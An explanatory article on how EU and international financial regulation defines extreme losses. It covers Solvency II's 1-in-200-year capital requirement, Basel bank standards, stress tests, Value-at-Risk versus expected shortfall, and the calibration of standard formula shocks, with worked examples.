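# "Severe but plausible" and 1-in-200-year losses: how financial regulation defines extreme events, and what it leaves out

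## Capital, solvency and stress tests: the basics

Solvency regulation requires insurers and banks to fund themselves partly with their owners' money, so that owners bear heavy losses before policyholders or depositors do. The rules must define how large a loss a firm has to be able to survive, and two definitions dominate. In the European Union, insurers must be able to absorb all but the worst 0.5% of one-year outcomes, which the industry calls surviving a 1-in-200-year loss. Bank supervisors test whether banks would survive "severe but plausible" scenarios.

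### How capital absorbs a loss

Capital is what a firm's assets are worth beyond what it owes. Insurance law calls this "own funds" and also counts some subordinated debt, whose holders are paid only after policyholders. Capital is a source of funding, like a deposit or a bond, and the firm has already spent the money on loans and investments. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, therefore warns that the common phrase "holding capital" is misleading, because it suggests cash kept in a vault. Capital can absorb losses because shareholders, unlike lenders, have no right to repayment while the firm stays in business.

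Take a small insurer with the following balance sheet.

| What the insurer owns | € million | How the insurer funds it | € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 85 | Technical provisions | 88 |
| Shares | 10 | Own funds | 12 |
| Property | 5 | | |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Technical provisions are the value of an insurer's obligations to its policyholders. Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as Solvency II, they consist of a best estimate (the probability-weighted average of future payments and receipts, discounted to today's value) and the margin another insurer would want for taking over the obligations. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, put technical provisions at 86.6% of insurers' liabilities in the second quarter of 2025.

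A windstorm then costs the insurer €5 million more in claims than it had provided for. Its assets fall to €95 million while its remaining obligations stay at €88 million, so own funds fall from €12 million to €7 million. The loss falls entirely on shareholders, not policyholders. If claims had exceeded provisions by €13 million instead, the insurer would have owed more than it owned, which is called balance-sheet insolvency.

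Supervisors step in well before that point. Suppose this insurer's Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the capital that Solvency II requires it to hold, is €8 million, and the storm reduces its capital from 150% of that amount to 88%. It must tell its supervisor immediately, submit a recovery plan within two months and normally close the gap within six, by raising capital or taking less risk. There is also a lower Minimum Capital Requirement, which must be between 25% and 45% of the SCR, so perhaps €3 million here. An insurer whose capital falls below this minimum has three months to restore it. If it cannot, it has to leave the market (Dieckhoff, 2015, *Understanding the Solvency II Balance Sheet*).

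A bank works the same way with a thinner cushion.

| What the bank owns | € million | How the bank funds it | € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | Deposits | 75 |
| Loans | 90 | Bonds it has issued | 19 |
| | | Capital | 6 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Some borrowers default every year, and the bank sets its interest rates to cover the losses it expects. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to pay nothing back. Ignoring its other costs, it breaks even by charging interest of slightly more than 5%. Capital is there to absorb unexpected losses, the amount by which losses exceed the average.

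Regulators measure a bank's capital mainly against its risk-weighted assets. They weight each asset by how risky they judge it to be, so a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. If the loans in the example have a weight of 50% and the cash and government bonds a weight of zero, risk-weighted assets are €45 million. The highest grade of bank capital, mostly ordinary shares and retained profits, is called Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), and the CET1 ratio is this capital divided by risk-weighted assets. If all of the bank's capital is CET1, its ratio is 6/45, or 13.3%.

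If borrowers default on €2 million more of loans than expected, capital falls to €4 million, risk-weighted assets to €44 million and the CET1 ratio to 9.1%, a drop of about 420 basis points (4.2 percentage points). An unexpected loss of roughly €4.1 million lowers the ratio to 4.5%, the international minimum in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Risk-based capital requirements* (2026). If the unexpected loss exceeds €6 million, the bank is insolvent and its bondholders start to lose money.

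Banks need much more than 4.5%, because regulators add buffers to the minimum. *Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework* (Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, 2026) puts the required CET1 ratio at around 11.2% in 2026 for the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises. The €6 million of capital per €100 million of assets is also about right, because the average for euro area banks without risk weights was just under 6% in 2025.

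A bank can also fail with its capital intact. If too many depositors want their money on the same day, it may be unable to sell its loans fast enough to pay them. This is a liquidity problem, and it has its own rules. Capital and liquidity problems can still make each other worse, since doubts about a bank's capital give depositors a good reason to withdraw their money.

### Distribution, tail and quantile

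How much capital a bank needs depends on how large its losses might be. If we wrote the loan losses from a thousand possible versions of the bank's coming year on separate cards, and stacked similar losses together from smallest on the left to largest on the right, most cards would be in tall piles around the average. Further right, the piles would shrink to two or three cards, and then to single cards with gaps between them. The outline of the piles is the probability distribution of losses, and the thin stretch on the right is its tail.

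A quantile is the loss at a given position when possible losses are sorted from smallest to largest. Among 1,000 equally likely losses, the 99.5% quantile is the 995th, because only five are larger. In finance, this quantile is called Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a firm will exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period.

Suppose the average loss is €0.9 million, card 995 shows €5 million and card 999 shows €6.9 million. Interest income covers the average loss, so the bank needs €4.1 million of capital to survive every year up to card 995. To survive every year up to card 999 it needs €6 million, which is exactly what it has. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2005) describes capital for loan losses the same way, as the difference between the expected loss and the VaR.

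Suppose card 1,000 shows a loss of €10 million. If it showed €90 million instead, the entire loan book, the 99.9% quantile would still be €6.9 million. A quantile marks where the worst cases begin and is unaffected by how bad they get. The Basel Committee deliberately leaves some of the tail outside the capital requirement. In its note, it rejects basing capital on the loss of a bank's whole loan portfolio in one year, on the grounds that such a loss is highly unlikely and that holding capital against it would be "economically inefficient".

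Average losses are fairly easy to estimate from past data. But nobody has a thousand years of loan records, so the extreme losses at the far right of the table have to come from a model, and the model's assumptions matter most where observations are fewest.

### Two ways to define an extreme loss

One way to define "extreme" is to fix a probability and derive the loss from it. Regulators decide how often they will accept a firm's capital running out, a model gives the distribution of losses, and the capital requirement is the loss at the chosen quantile. EU insurance law takes this approach. It sets the probability, and no one has to describe the event that would cause the loss.

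The other way, a stress test, starts from a scenario. A supervisor describes a bad few years in which, for example, unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third. Analysts then work out how many borrowers would default and how much money that would cost. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Stress testing* (2026) defines the pass mark, or "capital hurdle rate", as the amount of capital that supervisors or others find acceptable after the projected losses. If the example bank loses €3 million beyond its expected losses in the scenario, its CET1 ratio ends at 6.9%, so it passes if the hurdle is 4.5% but fails if it is 7%.

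That calculation uses no probabilities. Whether the scenario is too mild or too far-fetched is a matter of judgement, and the usual target is "severe but plausible". Finding the scenario's place among the thousand cards would require the kind of model that the probability method uses. But a scenario can include things that past data lack. The Basel Committee's guidelines allow for scenarios without historical precedent, for instance where the records contain no severe crisis.

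Banks face a probability rule as well as scenarios, and on paper it is stricter than the one for insurers. Large banks may, with their supervisor's approval, calculate risk weights for loans from their own estimates of how likely each borrower is to default. The Basel formula then converts each estimate into a default rate for a year so bad that the economy does worse only once in a thousand years. For a big company with a 1% chance of default in an average year, the formula in the 2005 note assumes a chance of about 14%. The Basel Committee concedes there that a 99.9% confidence level "might seem rather high", but explains that some of the capital that counted towards the requirement was of lower quality, and that the banks' estimates and the model itself could be wrong. The number is thus partly a safety margin for error and should not be read as a forecast that banks will fail once in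 a thousand years. The current Basel rules also set a floor that stops banks' own models from pushing total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

Most insurers calculate their SCR with the standard formula, a set of prescribed shocks and correlations. *The Standard Formula*, by Chaplin and Adams, lists the shocks, which include a 39% fall in the price of shares listed in developed markets (before an adjustment for recent market conditions) and a 25% fall in the value of property. The small insurer above would lose €3.9 million on its shares and €1.25 million on its property. Regulators set the size of each shock to match the 99.5% quantile, so these scenarios are a simple way to estimate a loss of a given probability. EIOPA also runs narrative-based stress tests of insurers, alongside the capital requirement.

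An insurer's SCR and a stress test differ mainly in how a regulator justifies the amount of capital required. The regulator has to defend a probability and the model behind it for the SCR, but the credibility of a scenario for a stress test.

### Who makes the rules, and whom they protect

Six bodies recur in any account of these standards.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Brings together central banks and bank supervisors from the major economies. Agrees international minimum standards for banks, which bind nobody until its members write them into their own law. |
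| European Central Bank (ECB) | Directly supervises the largest banks of the euro area and sets additional capital requirements for each. |
| European Banking Authority (EBA) | EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules and coordinates the EU-wide bank stress test. |
| Federal Reserve | US central bank. Writes US capital rules together with two other federal agencies and runs a yearly stress test of large banks. |
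| Bank of England | UK central bank. Its Prudential Regulation Authority supervises individual banks and insurers, and its Financial Policy Committee looks after the financial system as a whole. |
| European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) | EU agency that advises on and helps apply Solvency II. National authorities supervise the individual insurers. |

Insurance and banking rules protect different people. Solvency II makes protecting policyholders and other beneficiaries of insurance contracts the main objective of supervision. Supervisors should also take financial stability into account as a further aim, without undermining the main one.

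Banking rules are designed to protect more than the firm's own customers. A bank failure can interrupt payments and lending, and it can start a run on other banks that depositors suspect of having made similar loans, so governments tend to step in. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2023) gives that public safety net as part of the reason for having capital rules. Farag and colleagues explain that if a bank and its creditors expect a rescue, the bank takes more risk than it otherwise would, its creditors don't charge it for doing so, and taxpayers carry part of the cost. Capital requirements shift some of that cost back to shareholders.

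None of these rules is meant to prevent every failure. Farag and colleagues write that the Prudential Regulation Authority does not run a "zero-failure" regime. Some banks will fail, and its task is then to limit disruption to the services people depend on. For loan losses, the Basel Committee's note likewise starts from the frequency of bank insolvencies that supervisors are willing to accept. That frequency and the amount of capital that follows from it are policy choices, which governments revise. The Congressional Research Service reports that US regulators have issued a series of proposed and final rules since 2025 that would together lower the capital banks must hold.

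## What a 1-in-200-year loss means under Solvency II

Article 101 of the Solvency II directive, reproduced in full in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) equal to the Value-at-Risk of an insurer's own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. The article's other clauses determine which losses go into the calculation.

### Article 101 clause by clause

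The calculation assumes that the insurer is a going concern, meaning that it stays in business through the bad year. The SCR therefore has to cover the policies the insurer expects to write over the next 12 months as well as those already on its books. A motor insurer that plans to grow by a third needs capital for that growth in advance.

For existing business, the capital requirement covers only unexpected losses, since technical provisions already cover the expected ones. The article doesn't set this limit for new business, so on a plain reading the requirement could also cover losses an insurer expects on policies it has underpriced.

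The SCR must cover "all quantifiable risks". Article 101 lists six as a minimum: underwriting risk in non-life, life and health insurance (the risk that claims cost more than the insurer assumed), market risk, credit risk and operational risk. Operational risk includes legal risks but excludes risks from strategic decisions and damage to reputation. An insurer whose expansion into a new country fails, or that loses half its customers after a scandal, can suffer badly from a risk it did not have to hold capital against. Reinsurance and hedges reduce the requirement, provided the insurer also counts the risk that the other party fails to pay.

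The one-year period covers events that happen within the year, even if the insurer makes the resulting payments much later. Suppose a medical advance this June lengthens life expectancy. An insurer that pays pensions must then raise its estimate of payments for the next forty years, and the whole increase reduces own funds this year.

The phrase "1 in 200" goes back to recital 64 in the directive's preamble and does not appear in Article 101. Under the recital, ruin should occur "no more often than once in every 200 cases" or, alternatively, the insurer should have a probability of at least 99.5% of meeting its obligations over the following 12 months. These two standards are not quite the same. A life insurer whose assets have dropped below its liabilities may be able to pay every claim for years, because most of the claims are not due yet. Article 101 is based on own funds, so that insurer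 counts as ruined under it. The article prevails because recitals only explain a law's purpose.

### Value-at-Risk worked through

Let L be the amount by which own funds fall over the year. At 99.5% confidence,

VaR = the smallest amount x for which P(L > x) ≤ 0.5%.

The small insurer from the previous section has own funds of €12 million. Its possible losses might look like this (the figures are invented):

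| Fall in own funds over the year (€ million) | Probability | Probability of a larger fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0, or a gain | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0% |

To find the VaR, go down the last column until the figure is 0.5% or less. At €6 million it is 0.6%, slightly too high. At €8 million it is 0.4%, so the SCR is €8 million. (Real distributions have no such gaps, and the probability of exceeding the VaR is then exactly 0.5%.)

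The 0.5% probability of ruin applies to an insurer that holds only the required capital. This one has €4 million more, so only the €20 million loss, which has a probability of 0.1%, would ruin it. Under recital 63, insurers recalculate the SCR at least once a year, and sooner if their risks change significantly, so they have to meet the 0.5% target again each year.

### What the number does not mean

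The return period of a loss is one divided by its yearly probability, so a loss with a 0.5% yearly probability has a return period of 200 years. An insurer that suffered such a loss last year and has since rebuilt its capital still faces a 0.5% chance of another this year. If the probability stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in n years is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This is about 14% over 30 years, the length of many life insurance policies, and about 63% over 200 years.

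If 1,000 insurers each held exactly their SCR, about five would run out of own funds in an average year. How these failures are spread over time depends on how closely the insurers' losses are linked. If their losses were independent, more than ten would seldom fail in the same year. If only a shared shock could ruin them, all 1,000 would fail in one year out of 200 and none in the other 199, which is still an average of five a year. Real insurers are somewhere in between, since they own similar bonds and shares and insure houses against the same storms. Article 101 applies to each insurer separately and sets no limit on how many may fail at once.

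A loss can be more or less rare than the event that caused it, though people confuse the two. A storm of a strength seen once in 200 years may cost an insurer very little if its customers live elsewhere or its reinsurers pay. An ordinary flood can ruin an insurer whose customers all live in one valley.

An insurer can also suffer its 1-in-200-year loss when two less extreme losses happen in the same year. Suppose it has two independent risks, storms and share prices, both normally distributed, and the 1-in-200-year loss on each is €5 million. The 1-in-200-year loss on the two together is about €7.1 million, because large losses on both rarely happen in the same year. The most likely way to lose that much is to lose about €3.5 million on each, and a loss of at least that size on share prices alone has a return period of only 29 years.

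### Where 99.5% came from

The EU's previous rules, Solvency I, set capital requirements as a fixed percentage of an insurer's business. *Why and how to reform the solvency requirements for European insurers*, an article from the early reform debate, gives the rates as 4% of reserves for life policies in euros and up to 16% of premiums in property and casualty insurance. These rates were not tied to any probability of failure and took no account of how risky an insurer's investments were. KPMG's *Study into the methodologies to assess the overall financial position* (2002), which the European Commission ordered, broadly favoured rules that reflected each insurer's own risks.

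Some countries developed risk-based capital rules before the EU did. Insurance Times reported that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, proposed a risk-based capital requirement for non-life insurers and guidance for each firm on how much capital it needed. In *Developing a New Insurance Solvency Regime in the European Union*, O'Brien (2006) describes the resulting regime, which required all insurers to assess their own capital needs, and expected it to help inform the EU's plans. The FSA's benchmark for those assessments was 99.5% confidence over one year. CEA, the European insurers' federation, compared the British model with its Dutch and Swiss counterparts and with Solvency I. Australia's rule for insurers' own models uses the same 99.5% level. The Institute of Actuaries of India's *Risk Based Capital Update* (2022) summarises that rule as requiring enough capital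 to keep the probability of default within a year at 0.5% or less.

In July 2005, the Commission introduced a 0.5% yearly probability of ruin as a working hypothesis for consultation. Insurers in 24 countries then calculated how it would affect their capital requirements. The new requirement was one to three times as high as the old one for life insurers and 2.5 to 4.5 times as high for non-life insurers, although much of the non-life increase disappeared once the comparison accounted for new ways of valuing assets and liabilities. The industry overall already had enough capital to comply, but some small non-life insurers did not.

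After seeing these results, the Commission compared the 0.5% target with a stricter one and a looser one. A stricter target would have protected policyholders better, but it would have raised insurers' costs and made them less competitive with foreign insurers. A looser target would have had the opposite effects. The Commission rated the options with plus signs rather than in euros, and kept 0.5%, which it considered an appropriate balance.

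It also argued that 0.5% corresponded roughly to a BBB credit rating, the lowest grade that counts as secure. This is the closest thing to a derivation of the figure, but it is loose. The KPMG study reproduces the scale that the rating agency Standard & Poor's used at the time. Insurers with 100% to 125% of the capital that the agency's model called for were "good" and likely to be rated BBB, and those with less than 100% were "vulnerable". The scale compares the capital an insurer has with the capital the model called for, and contains no probabilities. Reaching 0.5% requires a default rate for BBB companies, and the actual rate has on average been lower, at a few tenths of a percent a year or less. KPMG also warned that the choice of factors in such models was subjective and arbitrary, and that insurers with secure ratings had failed.

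The documents show that the 99.5% level the Commission chose was already in use, that most insurers could afford it, and that it looked reasonable next to credit ratings. One of the aims stated in Recital 64 is to align capital requirements with industry practice. The Commission could have defended 99% or 99.8% with much the same arguments.

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, argues that nobody can know whether insurers' capital really achieves the probability regulators have chosen. Many insurers have about 15 years of usable data, and the small fluctuations in those years do not show how extremes behave. He gives the example of a stock market that has fallen by half. Panic might then drive it down by 80%, or the authorities might suspend trading and pump in money so that it falls no further. Past data cannot show which would happen. He adds that conditions 200 years ago, just after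 the Napoleonic Wars, have little relevance to a modern insurer.

Simple arithmetic supports Frezal's argument. If the yearly probability of ruin is 0.5%, an insurer has a 93% chance of surviving 15 years. If the true probability is 2%, four times as high, the chance is still 74%. Fifteen years of survival are therefore weak evidence of which probability is correct. Pooling many insurers would help if they failed independently, but a shared shock that has not happened yet would be missing from all their records. Frezal concludes that the calculation gives an "illusion of comfort", and he wants actuaries to state their margins of error. His argument is strong against reading 99.5% as a measurement but weaker against using it as a common yardstick, because regulators need some rule for deciding when one insurer requires more capital than another.

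An insurer can fail without its customers losing money. The Lloyd's Market Association (2020), presenting a study that it and other industry bodies had commissioned, reported that insurance creditors had been paid in full in every insolvency completed since 2004. Almost all the failed companies were small, unrated insurers in specialist markets. The finding excludes insolvencies still in progress, and most of the period came before Solvency II took effect in 2016. The industry bodies were also campaigning against proposed bank rules that they thought too harsh on credit insurance.

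### How other standards compare

The 0.5% target has since spread well beyond Europe. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) has developed a global Insurance Capital Standard for large insurance groups that operate across borders. According to the IAIS's *Insurance Capital Standard Calibration document* (2024), the standard's shocks should have a 0.5% probability of occurring within one year. The IAIS set some of these shocks by reference to those in Solvency II. It did this, for example, for short-term contracts that pay a regular income to people who are ill or disabled, because hardly any insurance group could supply ten years of data.

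Switzerland uses a different measure. The Swiss Solvency Test requires capital equal to the expected shortfall at 99%, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. For the example insurer, the worst 1% consists of the €20 million loss (0.1%), the €11 million loss (0.3%), the €8 million loss (0.2%) and part of the €6 million loss (the remaining 0.4%). The average is

(0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 6) / 1 = €9.3 million.

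The Basel rules set two further standards for banks. For loan losses, they use 99.9% VaR over one year. For losses on securities that banks trade, they use expected shortfall at 97.5%, over ten days for the easiest assets to sell and longer for others. The table applies all four measures to the same insurer, over one year in each case so that they can be compared.

| Standard | Measure | Capital for the example insurer (€ million) |
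|---|---|---|
| Basel rules, traded securities | 97.5% expected shortfall | 7.1 |
| Solvency II and the global Insurance Capital Standard | 99.5% VaR | 8 |
| Swiss Solvency Test | 99% expected shortfall | 9.3 |
| Basel rules, loans | 99.9% VaR | 11 |

The percentages alone don't reliably show which standard is stricter. The Swiss standard requires more capital in this case, even though its 99% is lower than the EU's 99.5%. If losses followed a normal distribution, the Swiss requirement would be only about 3% higher. The gap widens when very large losses are more likely than a normal distribution implies, because the Swiss measure, expected shortfall, takes their size into account and the EU measure, VaR, does not.

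Another weakness of VaR is that pooling risks can increase the capital requirement. Suppose an insurer covers a factory that has a 0.4% chance of burning down this year, at a cost of €10 million. The 99.5% VaR is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 0.5%. A second insurer covers a similar factory in another town, and its VaR is zero too. If the two insurers merge, the chance that at least one factory burns down is 0.8%, so the VaR rises to €10 million, even though the merged company has spread its risks better. With expected shortfall, the merged company's figure is never higher than the sum of the two insurers' separate figures.

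The Commission knew of these problems when it chose VaR. Many supervisors favoured expected shortfall, which also suited reinsurers better because they mostly cover extreme events. The Commission chose VaR because most insurers and banks already used it, and because expected shortfall needs estimates of losses even further out in the tail, where insurers often lack data and would have to guess. VaR is the benchmark, but insurers with their own models can use another measure if they show that it protects policyholders equally well. The usual justification for holding banks to 99.9% on their loans and insurers to only 99.5% was financial stability.

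### What happens below the SCR

An insurer that falls below its SCR still has more assets than liabilities. *Why and how to reform the solvency requirements for European insurers* argued that required capital should be a "shock absorber rather than a brutal axe". If supervisors closed every insurer that dipped into its required capital, that capital could not absorb losses. The article therefore favoured two thresholds, with light supervision above the upper one and wide supervisory powers below the lower one. The directive follows that design in what its recitals call a ladder of intervention.

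The lower threshold is the Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR). Insurers calculate it with a simple formula calibrated to an 85% VaR over one year, a loss with a return period of about seven years. In the example, the 85% VaR is €3 million, well within the range permitted for the MCR, 25% to 45% of the SCR.

The loss table also shows why supervisors become stricter as capital shrinks. If the insurer's risks stay the same, its chance of ruin over the next year rises as follows.

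| Own funds (€ million) | Position | Chance of ruin within a year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 150% of the SCR | 0.1% | Normal supervision |
| 7 | 88% of the SCR | 0.6% | Recovery plan within two months, SCR restored within six |
| 2.5 | Below the MCR | 20% | Short-term finance plan within one month, MCR restored within three, or the insurer loses its licence |

Supervisors can extend the six months by another three. If they expect an insurer's finances to deteriorate further, they can stop it from freely disposing of its assets, to keep money meant for policyholders in the company. They can also withdraw the licence of an insurer below the MCR before the three months end if its finance plan is clearly inadequate.

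After EIOPA has declared an exceptional adverse situation, such as a steep fall in financial markets, national supervisors can extend the recovery period by up to seven years. The reason, given in Recital 61, is that if every insurer had to raise capital or sell shares within six months of a crash, the sales would push prices down further. The extension is sensible for the financial system, but it makes supervisory intervention slowest in the kind of crisis that could ruin many insurers at once.

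### What the recent reforms changed

The EU has recently revised Solvency II, and the UK has written its own version since leaving the EU, but both kept the 99.5% confidence level over one year.

The EU's amendments, in Directive 2025/2, apply from 30 January 2027. They change how insurers value obligations due decades ahead and make it easier to use a milder shock for shares an insurer intends to hold for the long term. They also reduce the risk margin, which insurers add to the best estimate in their technical provisions. The yearly cost of capital used to calculate this margin falls from 6% to 4.75%.

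Such changes can matter as much as the confidence level. If a smaller risk margin lowers the example insurer's technical provisions from €88 million to €87 million, its own funds rise from €12 million to €13 million, or from 150% to about 163% of the SCR. Its investments and customers are the same, but it can now pay shareholders an extra €1 million and still report a ratio of 150%.

The UK went further. Its Solvency UK regime, complete since the end of 2024, assumes a cost of capital of 4%. The government expected this rate and other changes to the formula to cut the risk margin by about 65% for long-term life insurance and 30% for general insurance.

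## How insurers' extreme scenarios are calibrated

Most EU insurers calculate their SCR with the standard formula, in which each shock represents a 1-in-200-year change in one risk. CEIOPS, the committee of supervisors that preceded EIOPA, worked out most of the shocks in the years up to 2010. The European Commission (2014) then set the final values in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35*, and several of them differ from the advice it had received.

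### From shocks to a capital requirement

An insurer takes one risk and recalculates its balance sheet as if the shock had just happened. The fall in own funds is the capital requirement for that risk. It does the same for every other risk, starting from the original balance sheet each time. It then combines the results with a correlation matrix, a table that gives each pair of risks a number for how closely they move together. CEIOPS's *Solvency II Calibration Paper* (2010) gives the formula as

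SCR = √( Σ Corrᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of risks, including each risk paired with itself at a correlation of 1.

Under the prescribed shocks, the small insurer from the earlier sections loses €3.9 million on its shares and €1.25 million on its property. The correlation between the two is 0.75, so the capital requirement for both together is

√(3.9² + 1.25² + 2 × 0.75 × 3.9 × 1.25) = €4.9 million.

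This is 5% less than the €5.15 million the insurer would lose if both shocks happened at once. With a correlation of zero, the result would be €4.1 million.

The formula combines whole groups of risks in the same way. Suppose the insurer's shock for storms and other claims comes to €5.2 million. The directive sets the correlation between market risk and non-life insurance risk at 0.25, which gives

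√(4.9² + 5.2² + 2 × 0.25 × 4.9 × 5.2) = €8.0 million,

the SCR used for this insurer so far. (A full calculation would add operational risk and the risks on its bonds.) The three separate losses add up to €10.35 million, so the correlations reduce the requirement by 23%.

The correlations assumed between risks can affect the capital requirement as much as the shocks do. CEIOPS calculates that five equally large risks require 55% less capital if all correlations are 0 than if they are all 1. Smaller independent risks add little to the requirement. In CEIOPS's *QIS3 Calibration of the underwriting risk, market risk and MCR* (2007), a second, independent catastrophe a quarter as large as the first raises the requirement for catastrophes by only 3.1%.

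### Where the correlations come from

The formula gives the correct 99.5% VaR if losses follow a normal or closely related distribution. CEIOPS acknowledges that insurers' losses often don't. Many are skewed, reinsurance caps some at a fixed amount, and extreme losses tend to occur together.

One of its examples has two unrelated risks, each with reinsurance that limits the loss to €20 million. Losses on each risk reach that limit about once in 50 years, so the 1-in-200-year loss on each is also €20 million. In a simulation, the 1-in-200-year loss on the two together is about €34 million, but the formula with a correlation of zero gives only €28 million. To get €34 million from the formula, a regulator would have to enter a correlation of 0.445, even though the risks are unrelated. If the limit were €30 million instead, the correlation would have to be negative. No single correlation can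 be right for all insurers, because they buy different reinsurance.

The 2008 crisis strongly influenced the correlations for market risks. That year, European shares fell by 46%, US house prices by 19% and the pound by 24% against the euro. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe governments, widened more than ever before. These prices had not moved closely together in calmer years, so CEIOPS proposed higher correlations. Insurers objected that CEIOPS was relying on a single crisis, and it re-examined the data.

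CEIOPS then tested its proposed correlation matrix on a model of a typical European insurer. In the data, holding several kinds of investment made the 99.5% loss 17.3% smaller than the sum of the separate losses. The matrix produced a similar reduction of 16%. But CEIOPS had only 12 years of data covering all the main market risks, and credit spreads had jumped just twice in that time. The matrix therefore fits a short period that included a severe crisis, which is weak evidence about a 1-in-200-year loss. CEIOPS also examined individual pairs of risks and lowered the correlation between property and credit spreads from 0.75 to 0.5.

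Regulators are still revising these numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025), since published as Regulation 2026/269, lowers the correlation between falling interest rates and widening credit spreads from 0.5 to 0.25 because, according to the Commission, the largest moves in the two did not happen at the same time. The law firm Ashurst expects the amendments to apply from 30 January 2027.

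### The main shocks

The table compares the shocks that CEIOPS used or proposed in 2010 with those in Regulation 2015/35.

| Risk | CEIOPS, 2010 | Regulation 2015/35 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares listed in developed markets | 45% fall | 39% fall |
| Other shares | 60% fall | 49% fall |
| Mass lapse, most life policies | 30% of customers leave | 40% leave |
| Mass lapse, pension funds and similar clients | 70% leave | 70% leave |
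| Death rates rise permanently | 15% | 15% |
| Death rates fall permanently | 25% | 20% |
| New disability claims in the first year | 50% rise | 35% rise |
| Pandemic, extra deaths in one year | 0.15 percentage points | 0.15 percentage points |

Both columns aim at the same 0.5% probability. Four of the legal figures are nevertheless milder than those of CEIOPS, and one is harsher.

The 39% shock to share prices rises by up to 10 percentage points when prices are above their recent average and falls by up to 10 when they are below it, so that insurers need not sell in a crash. The amendments raise both limits to 13 points. The basic 39% shock is smaller than the 46% that European shares lost in 2008. For shares that an insurer holds for the long term, the shock is only 22%, provided the insurer can show that it could avoid forced sales for five years. The European Commission presents this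 lower figure partly as a way to get insurers to invest more in European companies.

The current formula's interest rate shocks cannot turn positive rates negative or make negative rates fall further. Euro rates turned negative and then fell further within a few years of Solvency II taking effect, so for insurers with long-dated obligations, the supposed 1-in-200-year shock was smaller than the actual fall in rates. The new shocks combine a proportional change with a fixed one. For example, a ten-year rate of 3% rises to 4.95% in one scenario and falls to 1.19% in the other, and the insurer needs capital for whichever costs it more. The new shocks can take rates below zero, but no lower than −1.25%.

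**Mass lapse.** Customers might leave a life insurer all at once after a scandal or a change in tax law, much as depositors run from a bank. If the insurer owes departing customers more than it has set aside for their policies, it loses money on each of them. CEIOPS cited the 2007 run on the British bank Northern Rock but said the evidence for calibrating the shock was poor. It kept its earlier figure of 30% "in the absence of better evidence". It set the figure at 70% for pension funds and similar clients because they are better informed and usually pay no penalty for leaving.

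**Natural catastrophes.** The formula covers windstorm, earthquake, flood, hail and subsidence (sinking ground). To calculate its loss before reinsurance, an insurer multiplies the value it insures in each zone by a factor for the country and a weight for the zone. In an invented example, an insurer covers homes worth €2 billion in a flood zone with a weight of 2, and the country's factor is 0.1%. Its loss is €4 million. Further correlation matrices combine the losses across zones and countries.

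The country factors contain most of the information about what a 1-in-200-year flood or storm would cost. The consultancy Milliman notes that some had not been revisited since 2010. EIOPA's *Opinion on the 2023/2024 (Re)assessment of the Nat Cat Standard Formula* (2025) gives climate change, new research and recent disasters as reasons for updating them. Insurance Journal's *Europe's Insurers May Face New Capital Rules for Climate Risk* (2025) reports new factors for 24 regions. EIOPA changed the flood factors of three countries and proposed adding seven more. It also wanted higher windstorm factors for Iceland and other regions, and higher hail factors for Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg.

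The Commission's amendments include new parameters for natural catastrophes that draw on this work. Under the amendments, insured cars also count at ten times their value for hail, compared with one and a half times for flood. Wildfire, drought and coastal flooding have no shocks of their own yet, though EIOPA is considering them. EIOPA has also consulted on how the formula could reward protection such as flood defences and stronger roofs. The options summarised in *EIOPA Consultation NatCat adaptation measures insurance* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) include adding new parameters for such measures and letting insurers use their own.

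**Man-made catastrophes.** For fire, an insurer assumes the total loss of its most valuable cluster of buildings within a radius of 200 metres. For aviation, it bases the loss on the aircraft it insures for the largest sum. For motor liability, the amended formula sets a minimum loss of €8.1 million before reinsurance. If all the policies have very high limits, the loss is €67,500 times the square root of the number of vehicles, subject to that minimum, which comes to €21.3 million for 100,000 vehicles. The Commission has raised the euro amounts by about 35% for inflation.

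The fire scenario would be the same for a fireworks factory as for a row of stone churches, so its probability must differ widely between insurers. When CEIOPS tested an earlier list of man-made scenarios in 2007, it admitted that they were not specifically 1-in-200-year events. It had picked scenarios it could reasonably expect most insurers to survive. CEIOPS later set up a task force with Swiss Re, Munich Re, Lloyd's and others to advise it on standard catastrophe scenarios, according to the group's report.

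### The pandemic shock

Article 143 of the regulation, reproduced in EIOPA's *Life-catastrophe risk sub-module*, adds 0.15 percentage points to the death rates that an insurer expects for the next 12 months, or 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 people at every age. In western Europe, roughly one in 1,000 people aged 40 dies each year, so the shock more than doubles their death rate, but it makes little difference to the rate for people aged 85.

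The shock applies only to policies on which deaths cost the insurer money. An insurer that also pays pensions would save money when pensioners die early, but it is not allowed to count that saving. CEIOPS justified this with historical evidence that influenza pandemics mainly killed young and healthy people, so the savings might not materialise.

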